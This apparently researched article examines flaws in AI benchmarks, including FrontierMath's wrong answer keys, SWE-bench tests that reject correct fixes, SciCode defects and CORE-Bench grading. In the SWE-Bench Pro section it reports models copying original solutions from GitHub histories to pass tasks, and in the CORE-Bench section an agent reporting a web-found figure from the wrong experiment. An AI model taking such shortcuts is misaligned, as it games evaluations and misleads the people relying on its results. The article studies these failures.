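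The model had the facts it needed in all of these examples, including how to find symmetry factors and that superconductors need mobile electrons. In the last one, it relied on a paper that did not apply. Most of the mistakes come from reading the question carelessly or not checking an assumption, so they are failures of reasoning, though some are close to slips. Another attempt would sometimes have given the right answer. On HLE-Physics, the model's pass@4 was 91.4%, nearly 13 points above its average.

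### Open problems in physics

Ansari and colleagues also tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. Agents of this kind had already succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The physics agents made much less progress and did not fully solve any of the problems.

One explanation, from Sous, is that the hardest part of physics is often deciding which calculation is worth doing, and a benchmark question has already made that decision for the solver. In 1983 the physicist Robert Laughlin wanted to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, which occurs in thin layers of electrons. A direct calculation would have involved far more interacting electrons than any computer could handle. Laughlin instead guessed a formula with the right general properties, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. A test could easily ask a model to calculate something from Laughlin's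 formula, but that wouldn't show whether the model could have come up with the formula itself.

Choosing such an approach takes judgement. Sous reports that models are still poor at it and that, during a research project, they make inconsistent choices, forget what they have already established and often struggle to work out what to do next.

The failed attempts are weaker evidence of this than they may seem, because human physicists have not solved these problems either, and the study does not describe the individual attempts in enough detail to tell bad choices from bad calculations. The contrast with mathematics is more informative, but it may have a simpler explanation. An agent working on a conjecture can often have a program check its proof, and start again if the check fails. Theoretical physics often has no such check, because an argument can be mathematically sound and still rest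 on a wrong assumption about nature.

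## FrontierMath: corrected problems and difficulty tiers

In June 2026 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies progress in AI, reported errors in 42% of the problems in its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, even though mathematics should be easier to mark than physics. Models scored much higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed about the same.

### How FrontierMath works

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a benchmark of problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, so that no model could have seen its solution. The answer had to be a whole number or another mathematical object that a program could compare with the answer key, and the chance of guessing it had to be below 1%. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for mistakes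 and ambiguity.

A model can think at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that produces its answer. The model gets one point if the answer matches the key and none otherwise, regardless of its reasoning.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* defines Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to problems suited to advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The first three tiers together had 300 problems, and Tier 4 had 50. When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, before Tier 4 existed, none of the six models Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

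OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to most of the problems, while most other developers have seen only 12 public samples. Contamination is therefore a bigger worry for OpenAI's scores than for its competitors' scores.

### Knowledge, execution and creativity

Problem writers rated each problem in Tiers 1–3 from 1 to 5 for how much background knowledge, precise execution and creativity it required. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* compares these ratings with the results of a Google model from 2025. The model did worse on problems that needed more background knowledge (a correlation of −0.22) and more precision (−0.24). The correlation with creativity was only −0.09, which could be due to chance.

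Epoch AI's explanation is that knowledge can replace creativity, so the result need not mean that the model was as good at creative problems as at routine ones. The model attempted a variant of a public sample problem about a function called the stack-sorting map. A solver who recognises the function can put the numbers into a formula published in 2020, while anyone else has to derive the formula. In one attempt the model recalled the formula, though it credited the wrong paper. An author's creativity rating may reflect how much creativity a problem demands of a solver who doesn't know the relevant literature. When a model has learned the relevant results, the same problem tests recall and careful calculation.

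Results from models that could search the web support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pools results from many runs. In 16 runs, ChatGPT Agent, which had web search, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. GPT-5, without search, added only one in 32 runs.

All three correlations are weak, and they come from the uncorrected problems. A long calculation gives the problem's author as many chances to make a mistake as it gives the model. If wrong answer keys were more common among problems that needed great precision, part of the −0.24 correlation would reflect the authors' mistakes. Errors spread evenly over the problems would have pulled all three correlations towards zero. Repeating the comparison on the corrected problems would help show how the errors affected the results.

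### From 5% to 42%

Early on, Epoch AI had experts review a random subsample of the problems a second time, and they found errors in about 1 in 20. In October 2025 it said its original estimate of the error rate was 7% and used 10% to be cautious, although it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. On May 11, 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. It released version 2 a month later. The counts below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

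| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". A few came to light in January 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes one problem with an error in the grader and another with an error in the problem statement. A public sample problem was also worded incorrectly. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, with 281,718,171,540, but had presumably been marked wrong because its author had meant to ask a different question.

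The small size of the early subsample is unlikely to explain why the first estimate was so low. Even if the experts had rechecked only 20 problems, a true error rate of 42% would produce one error or none in only about one in 3,500 samples. Unless the problems added later were far worse, the second reviewers must have passed many flawed ones. A likely reason is that solving a problem from scratch can take days, so a reviewer may follow the author's solution instead and miss its mistakes.

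At first, the models' answers did little to help find errors either, because when models fail 98% of the problems, one more rejected answer is no sign that the key is wrong. According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, the best score before the correction was 50%, by GPT-5.4 Pro. If the model lost credit on every faulty problem, those problems accounted for 42 of the 50 percentage points it lost. By then, a rejected answer from a top model was a good reason to check the problem.

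### How much the old scores understated

If models always lost the point on flawed problems, the highest possible score on the old version was 58%. The launch scores of 2% or less would then correspond to at most about 3.4% of the sound problems, so the models of 2024 really could not do this kind of mathematics. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would correspond to about 86% of the sound problems. The errors hardly mattered in 2024, but they later made a model that could solve most of the sound problems appear to solve only half.

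They may also have misled Epoch AI about what was possible. By October 2025, at least one model had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once, and further runs of GPT-5 brought diminishing gains. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and all of them failed. It estimated that the models of the time would never get past 70%, however many attempts they made. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach.

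If 43% of the 290 problems were flawed, that is about 124 problems, close to the 125 that the models had failed to solve. The match is partly luck, because models sometimes get credit on a flawed problem, and some of the sound problems were surely too hard for them. But in an experiment of this kind, a problem with a wrong answer key looks just like an impossible one, because a model gets no credit however often it answers correctly.

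### Did the ranking change?

Epoch AI reports that scores on version 2 are "higher across the board" and that the ranking is similar. The table shows several models' scores on both versions. The scores for the first three models come from Epoch AI, and the rest come from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consulting firm's article that relies partly on a secondary leaderboard.

| Model | Tiers 1–3, old | Tier 4, old | Tiers 1–3, new | Tier 4, new |
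|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 10% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 35% | – | 73% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | – | 48% | – | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | – | – | 88% | 78% |

Claude Fable 5 is a newer model than Gemini 3 Pro and was also scored on the corrected version of the test, so comparing their scores would not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the corrections. GPT-5.5 and the AI co-mathematician have Tier 4 scores on both the original and corrected versions, and each scored much higher on the corrected one.

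The corrections can barely account for all of GPT-5.5's rise on Tier 4, although Digital Applied attributes most of it to them. The model's score went from 17 out of 48 private problems to about 30 out of 41, a gain of 12 or 13. Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in the tier. To gain that much from the corrections alone, the model would have had to fail all 12 before and solve all 12 afterwards, but it still fails about a quarter of the tier. Some of the rise probably comes from chance or from differences between the two runs. The token limit can matter, for instance. GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1–3 with the usual limit and 29% with one ten times as high.

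Errors that make every model fail the same problems lower all the scores without changing the order. Suppose one model solves 80% of the sound problems and another solves 60%. If 42% of the test is flawed and both models lose those points, they score about 46% and 35%, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to about 12. A buyer choosing between the two would still pick the better model, but the scores would badly understate how much mathematics either can do.

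Correcting the marks changed the comparison between models on PHYBench, because its grader was sensitive to how models wrote formulas. FrontierMath's grader mostly compares values, so there is less reason to expect its errors to favour one company's model.

The gap between two models can change even when the overall ranking stays similar. The AI co-mathematician led GPT-5.5 by about 13 points on the old Tier 4 but by only three on the new one, a difference well within the margin of error. Its old score also came from a run without the computing limits that applied to the other models.

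### When the hardest tier is no longer harder

FrontierMath's tiers reflected difficulty for the models of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both did much worse on Tier 4 than on Tiers 1–3, and errors in the problems do not explain the difference, because they were slightly less common in Tier 4.

The gap between tiers has disappeared for Claude Fable 5, which scores 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Only 41 private problems remain in Tier 4, so each is worth more than two points, and a real gap of several points could go unnoticed. GPT-5.5 Pro still scores ten points lower on Tier 4 than on Tiers 1–3. For Fable 5, though, the label "research-level" no longer predicts much about whether it will solve a problem.

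This is probably because the tiers rank problems by how hard they are for people. A person may need years of study to understand a Tier 4 problem, and very few people have studied every field that FrontierMath covers. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* notes that breadth of knowledge gives models a huge advantage. Digital Applied reports that the average score was 19% on 23 problems from Tiers 1–3 in a competition at MIT with about 40 strong undergraduates and experts.

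For a model that already has the background knowledge, a problem's difficulty depends on the ideas and calculations needed to solve it, and a Tier 4 problem may not need more of these than a problem in a lower tier. The higher tiers therefore don't necessarily test more insight. A model with a high Tier 4 score isn't necessarily a good research mathematician, and the low scores of 2025 could have come from gaps in specialist knowledge as well as from poor reasoning.

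### Right answers without a proof

FrontierMath requires only an answer, although mathematicians normally need a proof. In its evaluation of Deep Think, Epoch AI warned that models can sometimes reach a correct short answer without the intended reasoning. When the model tried to derive the stack-sorting formula instead of remembering it, it succeeded only by working out small cases and guessing the pattern, without showing why the pattern should continue.

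A model can give the right answer with a wrong argument, as Deep Think did on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A snail must cross a large grid with hidden monsters, and the solver has to find how many attempts it needs to be certain of success. The answer is three. Deep Think gave that answer in four of its ten tries, but its reasoning was completely wrong each time. It described two of the snail's attempts and then argued that a successful third must exist, without saying what it was.

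FrontierMath would not accept a problem whose answer is three, because a model could guess it. This rule gives less protection against a model that extrapolates from small cases, though Epoch AI says it designs the problems to resist this too. Some correct answers come from the intended argument. Jonathan Novak, who wrote a Tier 4 problem that Deep Think solved, said its approach was "identical to what I had in mind".

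These shortcuts raise scores, while wrong answer keys mostly lower them. Removing the errors therefore gives a better measure of how often models find the right answer, but not of how often they could prove it.

One remedy is to have experts read the proofs. The First Proof project did this in 2026 with ten research problems whose authors had solved them but never published the solutions. Thirty referees graded 39 submissions from four AI systems and passed at least one submission on seven of the ten problems. The referees could also judge whether a proof was original and well explained, but experts have to repeat the grading for every new model.

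### Open problems and machine-checked proofs

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom have a computer check the proofs instead. Their benchmark consists of 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, a mathematician famous for posing hundreds of problems. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Each had to be important enough that a human who solved it could publish the result in a high-level journal.

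A model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The checking program accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the required statement and adds no assumptions. There is no answer key that could contain errors. Because nobody has solved the conjecture, a model can't reproduce a solution from its training data, although it can reuse techniques it learned there, and a new proof may be only a small variation on an old one.

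Epoch AI also has a set of open problems that ask for a concrete object, such as an algorithm, which a program can test. It acknowledges in *About FrontierMath* that this format favours certain kinds of mathematics. Low scores on this set are also hard to interpret, because the required object may not exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems cannot be solved. In the Erdős benchmark, by contrast, a false conjecture is still a fair task because the model can disprove it.

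Each model had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures and had to stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none, although Fable 5 had scored 87% on the ordinary FrontierMath problems.

A zero here is weak evidence about a model's mathematical ability, because mathematicians had failed to settle the conjectures, often for decades, and a model that finds a correct argument can still fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

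The budget also affected the score. Erdős's oldest open problem, from 1931, is about sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. It asks whether the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved during the benchmark run that no fixed fraction works, but the proof cost $405, so the official score does not include it.

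With larger budgets and repeated attempts, the model solved five of the conjectures. It failed in another 172 attempts at 56 of the others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 had been solved by October 29, counting solutions from anyone, and that many of these came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The 3% is therefore a fair measure of what one model could do under fixed conditions, but a poor guide to what AI can do with more money and more attempts. As solutions enter training data, Epoch AI can compare later models on the conjectures that were still open when those models' training ended.

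The main remaining risk in grading is that a Lean statement may not match what the mathematician meant. Suppose somebody enters Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but leaves out "greater than 2". A model could disprove this version with the number 2, and the checker would accept the disproof. Unlike a wrong answer key, this mistake would give the model a point it did not deserve.

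Something similar can happen when the original wording is unclear. In an earlier project by another team, an AI agent worked on an Erdős problem that used the word "density", which has several meanings in mathematics. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version is still open.

Fifty of the Erdős benchmark's 68 statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked them, but Epoch AI warns that errors may remain. Bloom has studied the five solutions, so he would probably have noticed if GPT-6 Astra had solved the wrong problem. A mistake that made a conjecture impossible to settle would be harder to notice, because the model's failure would look like any other failed attempt.

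## SWE-bench and CORE-Bench: correct work marked wrong

SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks, checks bug fixes with tests that developers wrote for one particular fix. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that many of these tests reject other fixes that work. SWE-bench relies on such tests because bug fixes have no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean, which accepts any correct proof of the required statement.

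### How hidden tests mark a fix

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real problem that the developers of an open-source program have already solved. The model gets the code from before the fix, along with the issue, which is usually a user's description of the problem. It has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code.

The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has never seen. The first group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the problem is gone. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so they should show whether the patch has broken anything else. The model gets the point only if every test in both groups passes.

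The tests usually come from the same change as the original fix, and their author only needed them to work with that fix. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A date field crashed when somebody submitted an extremely large year. The task was to stop the crash, but the issue doesn't specify what the field should return instead, and the hidden test accepts only the text "0-0-0". A programmer could sensibly stop the crash by returning whatever the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

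The original SWE-bench had 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. OpenAI knew that some of the tests were unfair, and in 2024 it hired software developers, 93 according to *UTBoost* (2025), to screen the tasks. They reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

### The audit of 138 hard tasks

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

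Of the 138 tasks, 82 (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too strict about how the programmer wrote the fix. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out. The other 5.1% had different faults.

One of the overly strict tests is for pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of how software is organised. The issue is a request for the diagrams to include type hints, which are short notes in the code such as "a: str", which marks "a" as text. The developer who originally fixed this put part of the solution in a new function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue.

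However, the hidden test file starts by importing `get_annotation`. If a model gave its function another name, or solved the problem without a new function, the import fails and Python stops before running any of the tests in that file. The model then gets zero even if its diagrams are correct.

A task from SymPy, a program for algebra, shows the other main fault. The original developer fixed three separate problems with one function in a single change, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

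The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with, and unfair tests are one reason a model might struggle. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, so 80.9% would be nearly perfect. But models were passing some of the flawed tasks, which pointed to another problem.

### When a model remembers the original fix

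GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was to let people edit existing records, but not add new ones, through a set of Django web forms. The tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a parameter of that name, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django 4.1 did introduce `edit_only`, and OpenAI concluded that the model had learned about it from the release notes.

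A better programmer who had never seen those notes might have named the parameter `allow_new` and failed. A model's result can depend on whether it recalls one name, even though the task looks like a hard test of programming. In that respect the task resembles the imaginary telephone directory test.

Contamination of this kind can change which model appears better. Suppose a benchmark has 420 sound tasks and 80 whose tests pass only if the code uses a name that the task never states. Two models each solve 90% of the sound tasks, or 378. The first also passes 40 of the other tasks because the right names were in its training data, while the second passes none of them. They score 83.6% and 75.6%, and a buyer would probably conclude that the first model is better at programming.

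Aggarwal and Hu point out that a model might also pass such a task by guessing the missing detail or inferring it from how the rest of the program is written, so a pass doesn't prove that the model remembered it. They suggest asking models for the detail with and without access to the code, and comparing models released at different times. If only models trained after the fix became public could supply the detail, they would probably be recalling it.

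OpenAI also tested for memory directly. It had GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench tasks for up to 15 turns each, trying to get them to reveal details of the original fixes. All three did so on some tasks, but the published examples vary in strength:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix that skips a database search when the username is missing. The hint it received included most of the issue's title, which already describes the desired behaviour, so a good programmer could have written something very similar from scratch.
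- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. But the fix had deleted that comment, so the model may have remembered the old code without knowing the fix.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and produced the issue, the corrected code and the exact line numbers. This is much harder to explain without memory of the fix.

These examples show that the models had seen at least some of the material, but they don't show how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

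### How many rejected fixes were correct?

OpenAI's engineers checked only tasks that were hard for o3. Aggarwal and Hu checked all 500 tasks by having two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each issue and its tests. A task counted as too strict only if both models judged that some reasonable, correct fixes would fail the tests. Among tasks that human reviewers had already assessed, this method caught 89% of the overly strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

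It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. The 30 best coding agents on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

The flagged tasks might simply have been harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude loosen the tests for those tasks, changing only requirements that the issue left open. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, 61% passed the loosened ones. A looser test will let more patches through even if the original was fair, so to measure this effect they also had Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged. There, 29% of the rejected patches passed, most of them from five tasks. Some of these patches were examined more closely. They fixed the reported case but usually missed a related one, so the original tests had probably been right to reject them.

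The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of correct patches. If every patch in that 61% were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points. Claude judged which tests were too strict and then loosened them, so any misreading of an issue could have affected both steps.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Hidden tests can also be too lenient. In an older study described in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), researchers read 251 patches by a GPT-4 agent and found that 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. In about a third of the cases, the issue contained the complete solution.

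In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for lenient tests in SWE-bench Verified. They added tests for parts of the code that the existing tests did not cover, then generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote further tests to catch them. The new tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Stricter tests can also mark correct work wrong. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS team found that its first set of new tests was tied to details of the original fix in 53 of the 500 tasks. The team corrected or removed those tests before the main evaluation, but other such tests may remain, so some of the rejected patches may have been correct.

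A leading score of about 79% on SWE-bench Verified could be up to 12 points too low because of strict tests, or 17 points too high because of lenient ones. If the errors cancelled out, the total would look right, but the model would still be losing points for good patches and gaining them for bad ones.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor, with 731 public tasks that often require changes to several files. Each task lists its requirements and the names of any new functions, which should have prevented cases like `get_annotation`. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

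In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then checked in two ways. In the first, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 (34.1%).

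When the agents identified a type of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The two reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could read the automated analysis after forming a first opinion. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

Some of the faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify a single space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

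The reviewers differed most on lenient tests, which let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents found them in 4.1%. This fault is easy to miss because it produces no failure to investigate.

The 80.3% score is odd if so many tasks were broken. It amounts to 587 passes, but if 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound. The top model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Lenient tests explain about 30 of these at most, which leaves at least 26 passes on tasks with other faults. (The engineers' figures leave at least 36.)

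Some of these passes could have come from guessing or memory, but models had also copied solutions. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had found solutions in the projects' records of past changes. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks, so the other 114 passes had come from copying rather than skill or recall.

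OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro five months after making it. It did not name a replacement, but called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired the benchmark instead. They repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642 in their October 2026 version. These 480 tasks are two-thirds of the original set, but in 228 of them the repair only changed grading files or added a fact about the test environment, and another 21 had no clear fault. The remaining 231 tasks are 32% of the original set, close to OpenAI's estimate.

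Of the 231 tasks, the largest group was the 141 whose tests required something the instructions did not mention. In one, two models followed the instructions and reported an app's name as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The team added the missing detail. It released such repairs only after an engineer who had never seen the original task passed the hidden tests by following the new instructions.

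Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the new set, all but four tasks, and the weakest of the 11 models solved 87.2%. The team had used failures by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find some of the faults. This may have helped those two models, since the team was less likely to notice faults that affected only other models. But Kimi K3, from a different company, scored 97.5%.

### Scientific code

Scientific code is also hard to test because two correct programs can produce slightly different numbers. SciCode is a benchmark of research problems in physics, mathematics and other sciences, each split into steps that a model must program. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked all 65 problems in SciCode's test set and found 263 defects, 192 of which could cause a correct solution to fail.

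Some tests required more precision than the computer's number format can hold. Others could be passed only if the model's program drew the same random numbers in the same order as the original. Most of the defects, such as a wrong sign in a formula for rotations, took specialist knowledge to spot.

After the corrections, the accuracy of 12 models rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on individual steps and from 9–27% to 69–92% on whole problems. The rise on whole problems is larger because a model has to pass every step to get credit, so a single bad test can erase the credit for four or five correct answers. The team reviewed its own corrections with no outside check, but for four of the models it traced every newly passed step to a specific documented repair.

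In those runs the models also received expert notes on the science behind each step. When Hu and colleagues withheld the notes, the accuracy of three leading models on individual steps fell from 92–97% to 80–83%. In some cases the models failed because they lacked knowledge. They did not know, for example, that light bouncing straight back off a material transfers twice its momentum.

In another problem, the question gave an unusual version of an equation, but all three models relied on memory and used the textbook version. Other failures were slips, such as halving a time step twice. Hu and colleagues describe the overall pattern as gaps in knowledge, but the notes also reminded models what the question asked and gave them something to check their work against. Comparing scores with and without notes therefore does not isolate the effect of missing facts.

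### CORE-Bench: when three runs agree exactly

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an AI agent can repeat the calculations in published research using the original code and data. It draws on 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences, and uses half of them for testing. At the hardest level, the agent has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results, such as how accurate a neural network was at a given point in training. It gets credit for a paper only if all its answers are right. The best agent scored 21% at launch.

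In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the hardest level of CORE-Bench. It ran in CORE-Agent, the benchmark designers' own scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and takes it through a task). The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it scored 78%. The score rose to 95% after the designers checked the answers by hand.

The final rise came partly from how the benchmark graded numerical answers. Some research code gives a slightly different result each time it runs, so a grader has to allow some variation. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. The benchmark accepted an agent's answer if it fell within that interval.

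The interval depends on the mean of the three results, m, and their standard deviation, s, which measures how far apart they are:

m ± 4.303 × s × √(1 + 1/3), or about m ± 4.97s

The 4.303 comes from a standard statistical table. It is large because three runs give only a rough idea of how much the results vary, and it would fall towards 1.96 with many more runs. The square root accounts for the uncertainty in the mean of the three runs.

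If the three runs give 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the mean is 0.82 and the standard deviation is 0.01. The grader then accepts anything from about 0.77 to 0.87.

If all three runs give exactly 0.8235, the standard deviation is zero, so the interval has zero width and the only acceptable answer is 0.8235. An agent is marked wrong if it gets 0.82350001 because a newer software version adds numbers in a different order, or if it reads 0.824 off a chart with rounded labels.

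Only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions had answers that varied between runs. For any numerical question among the other 164, the formula gave an interval of zero width, so the grader required an exact match.

The method could also accept incorrect work. Runs of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 give a range from about 0.72 to 0.92, which is wide enough to include results from an agent that used the wrong settings.

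Three matching runs don't prove that a result is fixed. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about which line on a chart was highest. The designers had got the same answer three times, but several agents gave a different one without any apparent mistake. The researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer could change. If a program gives one answer 80% of the time, three runs will all produce it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

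Nadgir and colleagues changed the grader to allow for tiny numerical differences and to accept unrounded answers when the answer key was rounded. They found 15 tasks with errors, including four that were impossible, for instance because a dataset was no longer online. They also found 20 tasks, including four of those 15, that an agent could answer without repeating the research. One asked for the label of a blue line, which an agent could guess because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order.

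The designers had raised the score to 95% by correcting wrongly rejected answers, but some of the original passes may have come from these shortcuts. On a revised set of 39 tasks without the known shortcuts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 90% in Claude Code. The difference is only a few tasks and the two sets are not the same, so it could be due to chance.

### The same model in different scaffolds

The change from CORE-Agent to Claude Code was worth 36 points to Claude Opus 4.5, about twice as much as the corrections to its marks. The effect on other models was different. These scores, from the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, are from before any checking by hand:

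| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of the four models in CORE-Agent and the worst in Claude Code. Testing every model in the same scaffold can therefore unfairly favour whichever model suits that scaffold.

The designers were unsure why Claude Opus 4.5 scored so much higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, they suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Later results don't fit either explanation neatly. On the revised tasks, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.4 scored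 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in OpenAI's Codex. Time limits don't explain GPT-5.4's low score in CORE-Agent, which allowed five hours per task, compared with 45 minutes in Codex.

Nadgir and colleagues read the records of these runs to see what had gone wrong. In one CORE-Agent run, GPT-5.4 found its data folder empty because of a broken link. It searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the link, and reported a figure from the wrong experiment. In Codex, the same model got the code running, hit a crash, changed one setting and finished the task.

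Agents that fixed the cause of a fault succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that abandoned the original code and wrote their own. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where different runs tried both approaches, so it probably doesn't arise because agents start again more often on harder tasks. Agents made direct fixes 82% of the time in the Codex scaffold and 49% of the time in CORE-Agent. Choosing between a repair and a rewrite takes judgement, so a model can show good judgement in one scaffold and poor judgement in another.

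Claude Opus 4.5 originally lost 58 points on CORE-Bench using the CORE-Agent scaffold. Switching to Claude Code recovered 36 of them, and rechecking the grading and removing an impossible task recovered about 18 more. This split is rough because the designers rechecked only the Claude Code answers, and some CORE-Agent answers marked wrong may also have been right. The model still failed two tasks, where it couldn't get the required software packages working together or pick out the relevant result.

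## Puzzles of increasing size and the mix of easy and hard tasks

CORE-Bench shows how much a scaffold and a grader can change the score on a fixed set of tasks. Another way to find out why models fail is to make one task gradually longer and see where they start to go wrong. Researchers at Apple did this with four puzzles in June 2025 and concluded that the models' reasoning collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size. Critics blamed the test. Later experiments suggest that the models often had the right method but made mistakes carrying it out.

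### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles because they could add pieces without changing the rules and use a program to check every move.

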